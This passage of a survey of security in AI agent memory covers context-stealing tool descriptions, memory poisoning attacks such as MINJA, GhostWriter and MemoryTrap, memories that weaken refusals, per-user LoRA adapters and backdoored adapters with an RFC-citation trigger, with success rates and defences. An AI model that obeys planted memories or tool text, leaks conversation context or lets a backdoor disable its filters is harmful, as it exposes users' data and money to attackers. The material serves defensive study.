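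The user has to install the tool first. The attacker knows which agent the user runs, but not the model behind it, the user's requests or the other tools. Jia and colleagues trained a small model to write convincing tool descriptions, using reinforcement learning on 800 simulated users. They scored each description by whether a test agent chose the tool and how much of the context the agent passed on.

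In a test of the attack on 200 new simulated users, an agent running on the open model Qwen-3-8B chose the malicious tool in 92% of cases when the target was the user's prompt and in 89% when it was the conversation history. Once it had chosen the tool, it reproduced the prompt almost word for word (a similarity of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect copy) and most of the history (0.85). The attack also carried over to six other models, including GPT-5.1. They chose the tool in 56% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the target.

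Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a malicious tool in 22 of 100 trials, and in those trials it passed on most of the context (0.77). The model may partly explain the lower rate, but the test was also harder for the attacker because Claude Code had 20 tools to choose from, while the simulated users in training had only three to five legitimate ones. When Jia and colleagues gave simulated users more tools, an attack aimed at the tool list became less effective. It is unclear how much a model would copy from a very long session, since the training histories had only three exchanges each.

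Existing defences did poorly. Four detectors that read tool descriptions missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious ones, because the descriptions sounded plausible and contained no obvious command. Two other defences, StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tune the agent's model to resist prompt injection. In the tests on conversation history, they cut the rate at which an agent using Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose the malicious tool from 67% to 6%. Jia and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models became safer mainly because they had become worse at using tools. The quality of the arguments they passed to tools did fall, from 3.55 out of 10 to 2.83 and 2.57. However, their rate of picking the correct tool fell only from 18% to 15% and 17%, which hardly explains such a large drop in successful attacks. The original model was also so bad at using tools that the result may not apply to a capable agent. A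 third fine-tuning defence, Meta-SecAlign, preserved more of the model's ability but left the attack success rate at 68%.

The harness could instead inspect arguments before it sends them. This is difficult because legitimate tools often need context too. A translation tool, for example, has to receive the text it translates. Calling a tool from a subagent offers some protection, because the subagent starts without the conversation's history and cannot pass it to the tool unless the main agent has copied it into the subagent's task.

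### Could a longer window replace training?

Compaction would matter less if context windows were too large to fill. Some researchers expect this, and argue that models could then learn a job without any change to their weights. Patel, who disagrees, summarizes their argument. A laboratory trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so training can be inefficient. How well the model learns within a session matters more, and that has been improving. New employees often need six months to become useful, so a model with a record of six months of work in its context window could learn the job from reading that record. Current windows are too small for that, since even Kfir and Kfir's user would fill one in about a month.

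Patel first questions whether skills learned from short training tasks carry over to long ones. He takes Amodei's remark about degradation as a hint that they do not, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Laboratories get good results in programming partly because a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical simulated conditions. Nobody can rerun a court case or an election this way, so a model would have to learn such work from a small amount of real experience.

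He also objects that learning in the prompt goes to waste. He estimates that laboratories spend 30–50% of their computing power on serving users. This work reveals what users want and where the model fails, but it does not improve the model. He argues that storing the experience of more and more users in a growing cache would not scale. People compress what they learn, which helps them generalise.

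This objection is strongest for a company that wants one model to learn from all its users. A personal agent has only one user, and it can save useful lessons in a text file. Compaction also condenses experience, though crudely. But notes on how to build one project are unlikely to make the model a better programmer on the next, and Patel hopes that changing the weights will improve this kind of general skill. Having one model learn from all users would also bring back the pollution and leaks that He and colleagues warned about.

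Researchers disagree about how hard it is to achieve continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights as it gains experience. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the model knew. An article in Transformer from the start of 2026 collected several views. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the problem is a major bottleneck. Amodei said in August 2025 that it may be "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, expected that simply scaling up current systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that models could transform society without continual learning.

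Google's Titans design falls between the two positions. It keeps the main model frozen and adds a small memory module that updates its weights whenever the input is surprising. This may cost much less to run than a giant context window, but users cannot read the module as they could a file of notes. *Transformer* points out that if a model updated its weights after every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily teach it to be racist.

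## Storing memories as text outside the model

An agent with a searchable text store can use a new entry in its next conversation without a training run, even if an attacker wrote the entry.

### From a web page to a purchase

Microsoft (2026) gives an example that covers the whole cycle of external memory. A company's finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The button is a link that opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember that Relecloud, a fictitious company, is the best cloud provider to recommend.

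1. Write. The assistant summarises the post, and its memory feature saves the sentence about Relecloud.
2. Store. The program files the sentence with the user's other memories. Many systems also compute an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning.
3. Retrieve. Weeks later, the finance chief asks for a comparison of cloud providers. The program computes an embedding q of the request and compares it with the embedding m of each memory, usually by cosine similarity, cos(q, m) = q·m / (|q||m|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. It selects the k memories with the highest scores.
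4. Use. The program adds those memories to the prompt. The model reads the sentence about Relecloud as something the user wanted it to know and recommends the company, which wins a contract worth millions.

Memory systems differ most in what they save. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) compares five of them. Letta saves whole interactions, others save a summary or extracted facts, and ExpeL saves action plans that worked. To change an answer, a poisoned entry has to survive this saving step, rank among the k best matches for a later request, and then influence the model. An attack may therefore change few answers even if its text is nearly always saved.

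### MINJA: poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

Early attacks such as AgentPoison (2024) relied on the attacker being able to edit the memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user account. MINJA requires all users to share one memory, in which the agent saves each question together with the reasoning that answered it. The agent later retrieves records of similar questions and imitates them.

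Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. He asks an ordinary question about A and adds that A's data is now saved under B, so the agent should refer to B. The agent reasons "Data of A saved under B", looks up B, and saves the exchange. The attacker then asks again with a shorter addition, and the agent still looks up B, partly because it retrieves the earlier record as an example. After several rounds, the attacker has dropped the addition entirely, and the memory contains innocent-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, those records closely match the question, so the agent may retrieve them and answer with B's data.

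Dong and colleagues tried nine such swaps in each of six settings. For most swaps, they mixed 15 attack questions with 50 harmless ones. They counted an injection as successful if the agent produced the redirected reasoning for an attack question. An attack counted as successful if the agent produced that reasoning for a later question from the victim.

| Agent's task | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
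|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medication records | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Injection success was above 95% in all six settings, as summaries of these results often say. Attack success averaged 76.8% but was below 70% in three settings, so the figure of more than 70% that these summaries also give is true only of the average.

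### How much existing memories protect

The health-record agent started with only four records, and the other agents started with none. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, suspected that a memory already in use would resist the attack better. They tried to redirect one patient's identifier to another's, using 50 differently worded sets of attack prompts. The memory was empty in some runs and held six correct records in others, two of them about the victim.

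| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six correct records | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six correct records | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Correct records can take places in the prompt that poisoned ones would otherwise fill, and the model may imitate the correct records instead. Retrieving more records brings more poisoned ones into the prompt. The tests in the last two rows also used four attack prompts instead of two. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records.

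However, their test covered only one pair of patients and one question, about the length of an intensive-care stay. Their attack was also weaker than the original. Dong and colleagues shortened the attack prompt until the added text had disappeared, but in the later example even the shorter prompt still names both patients. This extra text made the poisoned records a worse match, because the 2026 agent retrieved records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another.

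When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on patient records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on medication records, and it barely changed on shopping. None of the harmless questions mentioned the victim. The two studies suggest that a large store gives uneven protection and that correct records about the same subject help most, though a new patient has few of them.

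### Poison that arrives by email

A personal agent usually has its own memory, so an attacker can't use MINJA against it without taking over the user's account. But the agent reads the user's email, and anyone can send the user a message. Torres and colleagues built an attack called GhostWriter that exploits this. In one example, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

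The attacker doesn't know how the agent searches its memory, so he improves his chances in advance. He takes a public collection of business emails, sorts it by topic, and picks the set T closest to the request he expects from the user. With an embedding model E of his own, he then rewrites his message p until

score(p) = (1/|T|) Σ cos(E(p), E(qᵢ))

is high enough, where the qᵢ are the emails in T. In the experiments the attacker and the agents used different embedding models.

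Torres and colleagues ran 16 such attacks against the five memory systems with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent had already processed a simulated work week, so its memory was not empty. The agents saved about 98% of the poisoned messages. On average, a poisoned memory then changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time. This activation rate was lowest for ExpeL, at 28% to 63% depending on the model, because ExpeL treats memories as past examples and not as facts. All four models are small or inexpensive, so the strongest models could have different rates.

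The protection that Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues found may be weaker for an assistant that remembers addresses, deadlines and meeting times. A patient's identifier should never change, but these details do, so a useful assistant has to prefer the latest version.

### MemoryTrap: poisoning a coding agent's notes

Coding agents keep their memories in ordinary files, which other programs on the same computer can change. Cisco, a networking and security company, used this to take over Claude Code's memory. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher calls the vulnerability MemoryTrap.

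The version that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of files named MEMORY.md into the system prompt. The attack begins when a user asks Claude Code to set up a project from an untrusted source. Claude offers to install the software packages that the project needs, and the user approves. The package manager, npm, allows a package to run its own code during installation, and the malicious package uses this to make three changes:

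- It overwrites the memory file of every project on the computer.
- It adds a hook, a command that Claude Code runs before every prompt and whose output enters the model's context.
- It adds a line to the user's shell configuration that switches the memory feature back on each time Claude Code starts.

Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude obeyed it on every prompt. The researchers then planted bad security practices. When they asked where to store an API key, which works like a password for a paid service, the agent recommended a source file that would be shared with everyone who had access to the code. It advised against the safer alternatives and gave no warning. This was a demonstration, and Cisco gives no success rate.

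Anthropic responded in Claude Code 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This gives a poisoned memory less authority over the model, but a malicious package can still write one. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the user's account on the computer and any script that runs under it as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. That position is partly reasonable, since a program running as the user could insert insecure code directly. But a poisoned memory also keeps affecting the agent's advice in later projects unrelated to the malicious package.

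Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (April 2026) describes MemoryTrap as already fixed and as showing that one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents. Cisco's own account shows only that the poison persisted across projects, sessions and restarts on one computer. Cisco mentions the spread of insecure practices to teammates as a possible consequence.

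### Attempts outside research

The Relecloud story is invented, but Microsoft found real links of the same kind. Over 60 days, its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to plant promotional memories. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. A typical prompt was an instruction to summarise a page and remember the site as a trusted source. Free tools generate these links, and their makers advertise the tools as a way to get cited in AI answers.

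Microsoft counted attempts but does not say how many succeeded. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer worked. Every sender was a legitimate business. As of late 2026, the best-documented use of memory poisoning outside research is covert advertising, while the diverted emails and swapped patient records come from experiments.

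### Routine conversations that change an agent's rules

An agent can also save a dangerous rule that nobody planted. Suppose a busy user tells it several times in one week to send an email without showing a draft first. The agent may record that this user doesn't want to confirm emails, and a month later send an angry reply that the user would have wanted to reread.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, call this unintended long-term state poisoning. They tested for it in OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memories, its instructions and a profile of its user in text files. GPT-5.4 wrote the test conversations: 70 routine ones of 24 turns each, in English and Chinese, and four versions of each with one hostile message added, for a total of 350. After each conversation, the researchers compared the agent's files with their earlier state. They gave every changed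 file a harm score,

HS = W × (A + T + U) / 3,

and added up the scores. A, T and U run from 0 to 3 and measure how far the new text weakens the need for permission, widens the use of tools, and lets the agent act unchecked. The weight W is 3 for core files such as long-term memory, 2 for files about the agent's identity or its user, and 1 for short-term notes. A line in long-term memory that scores 2, 1 and 2 therefore adds 3 × 5/3 = 5 points.

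| Model | Routine conversation | Highest-scoring version with a hostile message |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.96 |

Xu and colleagues infer from the small gaps that routine conversations can be nearly as harmful as an injected attack. But each injected version also contains the routine conversation, so the gaps mainly show that one hostile message added little to the score. With Kimi K2.5, two of the four injected versions scored lower than the routine one. The scores for routine conversations are more informative than the gaps, and correspond to roughly one moderately risky line in a core file or several milder changes elsewhere.

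The researchers also expanded 50 real conversations from public chat logs to 24 turns. These scored lower than the synthetic ones but still produced risky changes with every model. To check the harm score, seven people judged 40 changes. The score flagged 87% of those that a majority considered risky, but also many that people found minor. The benchmark measures only what an agent writes down, so it does not show how often the agent would later act on it.

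### True memories that weaken refusals

Even accurate memories can make a model less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a stored memory that its user liked hiking. The agent treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions, while the same model without the memory refused. The paper calls this intent legitimation, which means that the model uses information about a person to infer an innocent reason for a harmful request.

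To measure whether memories make agents more likely to give harmful answers, researchers gave them the chat histories of ten fictional users and sent the agents harmful requests in eight categories, from self-harm to financial crime. They sent each request once without memories and once with three retrieved memories. An automatic judge decided whether each answer was harmful. The rate of harmful answers rose in all 25 combinations of five models and five memory systems. The relative increase ranged from 15.8% (GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, from 23.1% to 26.8%) to 243.7% (DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent, from 9.0% to 30.9%).

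To test whether the longer prompt alone caused the increase in harmful answers, Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness. Harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the theme, which suggests that the content of the memories matters. The study covers only single requests to agents without tools, so it does not show whether memories also lead an agent to take harmful actions.

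One remedy keeps the memories but has the agent identify those that might make the request look legitimate, then add a reminder not to use personal information to justify the request. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut harmful answers by 27.4% on average across three memory systems. Accuracy on ordinary questions about the user stayed about the same for two of the systems, but for the third, A-Mem, the score fell from 29.95 to 24.38.

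### What the defences stop and miss

A program can label each memory with its source and trust a stranger's email less than the user's own words. Torres and colleagues do this in a defence called AM-Sentry. In its middle setting, a language model scores each candidate memory from 0 to 1 for usefulness u, reliability r, type t and origin o. An instruction has type 1, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0. The user has origin 1 and an untrusted email 0.2. The program saves the memory only if

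0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6.

An instruction in an untrusted email has a risk of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the program rejects it. A false address in the same email has a risk of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and if the model rates it essential (u = 1), the program saves it even with a reliability of zero. The formula is good at stopping commands, but GhostWriter also works with false facts and polite requests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this setting admitted 70% to 84% of such entries.

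The strictest setting uses a seven-item checklist and a second model that looks for signs that the attack has misled the first. With this setting, three of the models saved only 15% of poisoned entries on average, but Llama still saved 77%. When Torres and colleagues also screened memories at retrieval, the attack's overall success rate fell below 12%, or to 20% with Llama, and the agents remained nearly as useful. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence. A source label would also fail against Microsoft's "Summarize" links if the assistant treated the pre-filled prompt as the user's own message.

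Judging an entry by its wording is less reliable. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the messages containing commands but only 6% of those containing false statements or polite requests. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had a model give each entry a trust score. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which left the memory empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a perfect score to 82 entries, 54 of them poisoned.

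Asking the user to confirm a new memory helps when the user can check it independently, for example by phoning the colleague whose address has supposedly changed. It helps less if the questions come too often. Xu and colleagues built a defence called StateGuard, in which models review every change to the agent's files after a conversation and undo the risky ones. Its most thorough version, with three models voting, reduced the harm score to 0.14 or less for every agent. It missed about 5% of risky changes, but it also undid between 49% and 61% of harmless ones. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user about flagged changes instead of undoing them, but the user would then be asked about roughly half of the harmless changes and might soon approve everything without reading. Confirmation also works only if every change goes through the memory feature, and MemoryTrap bypassed it by writing to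 the files directly after the user had approved something else.

Expiry limits how long a forgotten entry can do damage. It does little against an attacker who can choose when to act. Dong and colleagues point out that such an attacker can poison the memory just before the victim's question. Expiry can even help the attacker, because it also removes correct records, which protected the agent in the health-record tests.

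Separating memories by audience is the most direct defense against MINJA. If each user has a separate store, one user's questions can't create records for another, although the agent also can't learn from other users. GhostWriter still works, since its message arrives through the victim's own inbox. Within one user's store, separation can also protect contextual privacy by keeping a diagnosis out of the memories the agent searches when it writes to an employer. It would not prevent intent legitimation, because the memories that make a request seem legitimate tend to be about the same subject as the request and would be in the same compartment.

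All of these checks can fail if they look at one entry at a time. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes EvoBreak, an attack that uses several tasks and stored experiences, each of which looks harmless when reviewed separately. A check across sessions could in principle catch the combination, but giving a model the full log may not be enough. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) reports that a detector given the full log lost about half its detection rate on attacks that were visible only across sessions, even though the log fitted easily into its context window. His benchmark is small and uses models from one company. Checking across sessions also requires keeping the logs, which works against expiry and separation.

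### Reading and deleting a memory

Users can inspect external memory directly. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, lists its saved memories in the settings, where a user can delete individual memories or switch the feature off. The next prompt no longer includes a deleted memory. But users can't always tell that an entry is false by reading it. A wrong email address looks like any other, so the user needs to know where it came from and when the agent saved it.

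Deletion becomes harder once the agent has reused the entry. Some memory systems merge a new detail into an older memory, and others summarise or link several memories. A false address could then appear in the original email, an extracted contact and a summary of the week's work. If the user deletes the contact, the agent may find the address again in the summary. Cleaning up after MemoryTrap would similarly mean removing the hook, the shell setting and the text in every memory file.

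Summaries make this worse because they tend to lose the record of where their content came from. Azarafrooz describes a secret that an agent reads from a configuration file, rewrites as neutral prose in a weekly digest, and later sends out attached to a status update. Nothing in the digest marks the sentence as secret, and a search for the original wording might not find it. A memory system can reduce the problem by recording which entries went into each summary. When a user deletes an entry, the system can discard the summary and write a new one from the remaining entries. This takes a few model calls and works only if the system has kept those records from the start. It can't recall copies already sent by email.

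## Training a separate adapter for each user

People can't read an adapter the way they can read a stored sentence, but an agent can use one without searching stored memories or adding them to its prompt. In 2024, He and colleagues proposed training a few prompt vectors for each user but did not test the idea. Researchers have since built larger sets of weights for individual users and compared them with stored text.

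### How LoRA works and what it costs

A layer of a language model multiplies its input, a vector x, by a matrix of weights W. LoRA freezes W and adds a trained correction BA, so the layer computes

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax).

If W has m rows and n columns, A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. Developers choose r, the rank, to be far smaller than m or n. A reduces the input to r numbers and B expands them to m, so the correction can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions. Training adjusts only r(m + n) numbers instead of mn.

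Developers often adapt just the query and value projections, the matrices that produce the queries and values used in attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, the query matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The value matrix has 4,096 columns but only 1,024 rows, because the model has 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. At rank 8, one layer needs

8 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 8 × (1,024 + 4,096) = 106,496 numbers.

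Across the model's 32 layers, the adapter has 3,407,872 parameters, which take up 6.8 MB at 16 bits each. A full copy of the model is more than 2,300 times larger. For a million users, the adapters would take up 6.8 TB, compared with 16,000 TB for full copies.

Serving the adapters also takes fairly little computation and memory. The server can compute Wx for many users' requests together and then add each user's own B(Ax). A loaded adapter of this size takes up as much accelerator memory as the key-value cache of 52 tokens. The server could instead add BA to W in advance, which saves a step on every token, but that copy of the model would suit only one user. The company also has to attach the right adapter to every request, because a mix-up would give one user an agent that had learned from another user's data.

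### How much an adapter can store

In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model with an adapter could recite text it had been trained on. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, giving each model only a question as a cue. In one test, the answer was a long passage in which anywhere from none to all of the tokens had been replaced by random ones. In the other, the model had to give the number listed for a name in a phone book.

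Training reduces the loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct next token. They found that the reduction follows

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b,

where r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text in tokens, and the other values depend on the model and the data. With α and β positive, a higher rank reduces the loss more and a longer text makes the reduction smaller. The formula explained more than 98% of the variation in every setting. However, they left out runs whose final loss was 0.69 or less, so it describes an adapter that is still filling up.

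A model can have a low average loss on a text and still fail to recite it. When a model always picks the most probable token, it is certain to pick the correct one if that token's probability is above 0.5, which corresponds to a loss below −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If an answer has 100 correct tokens, 99 with a probability of 0.999 and one with 0.3, the average loss is only 0.013. But the model may well pick a wrong token at the position with 0.3, and it then generates the rest of the answer from text that contains the mistake. In one set of experiments, a single position accounted for 28% of all first errors.

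Xu and colleagues therefore changed the training to concentrate on tokens that were still below the threshold. They call the method MemFT. One version of it also gives priority to the text around the first error, and it did best on the phone book:

| Rank | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, MemFT | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, MemFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 8.5% |
| 8 | 28.0% | 45.7% | 55.5% | 58.8% |
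| 16 | 37.8% | 70.7% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| 32 | 47.0% | 96.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 59.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of numbers recalled without an error. They show that the same number of weights can hold quite different amounts, depending on the model and how the developer trains it. No version of MemFT was always best. With Llama on long passages of random tokens, the version in the table did worse than ordinary training at rank 10 and above, while a simpler version recalled every token at rank 16. All the models had about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

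An adapter can also memorize examples without learning the rule behind them. In a smaller test, Qwen was trained on 500 examples of the sum 3x + 5y + 7. With ordinary training at rank 16, it correctly answered 100% of the questions it had seen but only 41% of new ones. MemFT raised accuracy on new questions to 54%. An assistant trained on a user's past decisions could reproduce them and still predict the next one wrongly.

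### Trained weights compared with retrieved text

A personal agent has to recall details such as account numbers exactly, write in its user's style, and recognize when it has never been told something. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) tested these abilities separately, comparing one adapter per user with a search over the same history.

For the factual tests, an AI model wrote backstories of about 3,000 characters for 50 fictional users. Each adapter had rank 128 and covered four attention matrices per layer, and training took at most ten minutes on one accelerator. On Llama 3.1 8B, which Deng also tested, an adapter of that kind would take 218 MB, for roughly 3 KB of text. The retrieval system placed up to five passages in the prompt, along with an instruction to say that the subject had not come up if the passages were irrelevant. Half of the questions asked about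 facts in the backstory, and the other half about plausible facts that were missing from it. The results with Qwen3-4B were:

| Memory | Correct when the fact was present | Correct when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Retrieval, with the instruction | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Adapter | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Adapter, with a similar instruction | 70.7% | 53.3% |

The adapter recalled more facts, but its answers seldom indicated when one was missing. When asked about a peanut allergy the user had never mentioned, the model tended to make something up. An instruction not to invent memories helped a lot, but the adapter was still 45.7 points behind retrieval. With Llama the gap was 79 points. Invented answers could be dangerous in an agent that acts on them, because a made-up permission or address may look just like a real one.

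Retrieval's poor score on facts that were present is probably weak evidence about its search. A backstory of 3,000 characters is under 700 tokens, so five passages of 256 tokens could hold all of it. The model more likely applied the instruction too broadly and answered that it didn't know facts that were in its prompt. Deng's introduction gives the adapter's recall as 56.3%, but the results table gives 73.7%. The adapter leads on that measure either way, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

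For style, Deng trained adapters on stories by 50 real authors and measured the probability the model assigned to the endings of unseen stories. With Qwen, the adapter raised log-probability by 0.473 per token, making the average token about 60% more probable. Retrieval raised it by 0.060, and putting the whole history in the prompt by 0.076. This supports the idea that trained weights suit habits that are hard to write down. With Llama, however, the adapter's lead over retrieval fell from 0.413 to 0.003. When models judged the finished text, one of Anthropic's chose the adapter's version in 59.8% of comparisons, but Amazon's Nova Premier did so in only 45.9%.

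The adapters did badly on real product reviews. They predicted the reviewer's star rating correctly 31.5% of the time, while always guessing five stars would have scored 59.5%. Deng says the adapters failed to follow the required format, since restricting the output to the digits 1 to 5 raised accuracy to 100%. That explanation is hard to accept because accuracy was still only 34.2% when Deng read the badly formatted answers generously, and a perfect score on other people's ratings is implausible enough to need an independent check.

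### RPMem: producing an adapter without retraining

Ten minutes of training may be acceptable once a month but not after every conversation. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, replaced training for each user with a set of shared networks that turn conversations into LoRA weights. The system handles a new session in three steps:

1. An encoder reads the session and compresses it into a block of numbers, q, whose size does not depend on the session's length.
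2. A small network called a gate merges q with the user's accumulated memory, h.
3. A decoder converts the merged memory into the matrices A and B for the model that serves the user.

The gate computes the new memory as

h_new = z ⊙ h_old + (1 − z) ⊙ q,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and every entry of z lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.9 keeps 90% of the old number and takes 10% from the new session. To train the encoder and decoder, Zhao and colleagues made the model with the generated adapter predict the same next tokens as a model that had the session in its prompt. They then trained the gate on questions from the intended application.

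RPMem with Qwen3-8B answered 85.52% of questions correctly on PERMA, which tests whether an agent keeps track of preferences over many sessions. Putting the full history in the prompt scored 12.98 points lower, ordinary fine-tuning 25.17 points lower, and Metis-9B, a model with a built-in trainable memory, 5.32 points lower. RPMem had the highest score on another test, PersonaMem-v2, but it was only 40.22%. These comparisons favour RPMem somewhat, because its gate was trained on part of each benchmark, while several of the text-based methods used an unmodified general-purpose model. Text-based memory did better when the history was short. With ten turns between a stated preference and the question, a text memory called LightMem scored 81.30% and RPMem 69.81%. After 300 turns, RPMem was slightly ahead, at 74.81% to 73.52%.

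RPMem takes little computation to run. After 64 sessions, it took 0.043 seconds to add another, compared with 12.6 seconds for the text memory Mem0. With histories of about 32,000 tokens, answering a question took 0.055 seconds of model time, compared with 4.287 seconds when the history was in the prompt. RPMem stored 36.6 MiB per user regardless of the number of sessions, far more than the 0.14 MiB of text in the 64 sessions. Training the shared encoder and decoder took an estimated 338 GPU-hours.

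General ability declined modestly, with accuracy falling from 75.2% to 73.8% on school mathematics and from 81.7% to 77.9% on a test of following instructions. The drop in instruction following might matter more for a coding or payment agent than for a chatbot.

Ordinary adapters and prompt vectors work only with the model they were trained for. With RPMem, a company that replaces its model keeps every user's h and trains one new decoder for everyone. Zhao and colleagues switched from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B halfway through users' histories and still got 85.37% on one part of PERMA. Switching from the larger model to the smaller one gave 76.02%.

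### Backdoors in adapters from strangers

Separate adapters, like separate text stores, stop one user's messages from changing another user's agent, but this protection doesn't extend to weights that users share. All users share RPMem's encoder, decoder and gate, so if a company later trained these on users' conversations, one user's messages could again change other users' agents.

Isolating an adapter does not make it trustworthy, though. People download adapters from public sites such as Hugging Face, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows how easily a malicious publisher could hide a backdoor in one. Lelle trained rank-16 adapters that turned a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a filter for prompt injection. The training set had 546 examples, each labelled as an attack or harmless. Lelle then added copies of real attacks, labelled them "harmless",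 and began each with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which refers to a numbered internet standards document.

With 10 poisoned examples, the trigger let through 1.7% of the attacks in the test set, no more than with a clean adapter. The average rose to 31% with 15 examples, 56% with 19 and 92% with 23. With 25, which made up 4.4% of the training set, every triggered attack got through. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed around 95%, so a normal test would not have revealed the poisoning. On a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, five examples were enough to let through 58% of attacks. A lower rank gave some protection, with 25 examples letting through 53% of attacks at rank 8.

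The backdoor often responded to more than its exact trigger. In the adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs triggered it 96% of the time, but similar citations of other standards did so only 17% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B responded to a different part of the phrase, the lowercase word "per". Any opening that began with that word disabled the filter about 90% of the time, so a user could trigger the backdoor by accident. With a longer trigger about an administrator's authorisation, the backdoor still worked after some changes of wording but did not respond to other kinds of phrase.

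This matters for detection because a defender has to guess roughly what the trigger looks like. Lelle's detector put 21 phrases in front of known attacks and looked for phrases that let unusually many attacks through. When at least some of the phrases mentioned an RFC, it perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. Without any such phrase, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the measure, and the ones it missed had weaker backdoors. Four clean adapters are too few to estimate how often it would raise a false alarm. Lelle also found a pattern in the weights that identified every poisoned adapter on the 1.5B model without running the model, but on the 7B model the same measure was only moderately better than guessing.

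Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, try to suppress a backdoor without finding its trigger. They start from an earlier discovery that a model's internal activations shift in a consistent direction when it reads a harmful request, and that this direction governs whether it refuses. For each layer, they average the activations on harmful prompts and subtract the average on harmless ones. They do this with and without the suspect adapter. LoRA-Patch then changes the activations h in the last eight layers to

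h + 1.1b + 0.6o,

where b is the refusal direction of the trusted base model and o is the part of the adapted model's direction that is at right angles to b, both scaled to length 1. Neither the model's weights nor the adapter's change.

Huo and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. The patch cut the average success rate from 76.8% to 39.0% on Llama 3 8B, from 73.7% to 40.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 78.2% to 50.1% on Mistral 7B. It also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by about two points. The remaining success rates are still too high for a safe agent, and the patch was less effective when the attacker knew about it. When the backdoored adapters were trained to keep the base model's refusal direction, the patch reduced attack success by only 21.5% in relative terms, compared with 55.6% without that training.

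LoRA-Patch would probably not help against a backdoor that changes a payment address. The method strengthens refusals of harmful requests, and a request to pay an accountant is not harmful in itself.

### Poison in the user's own history

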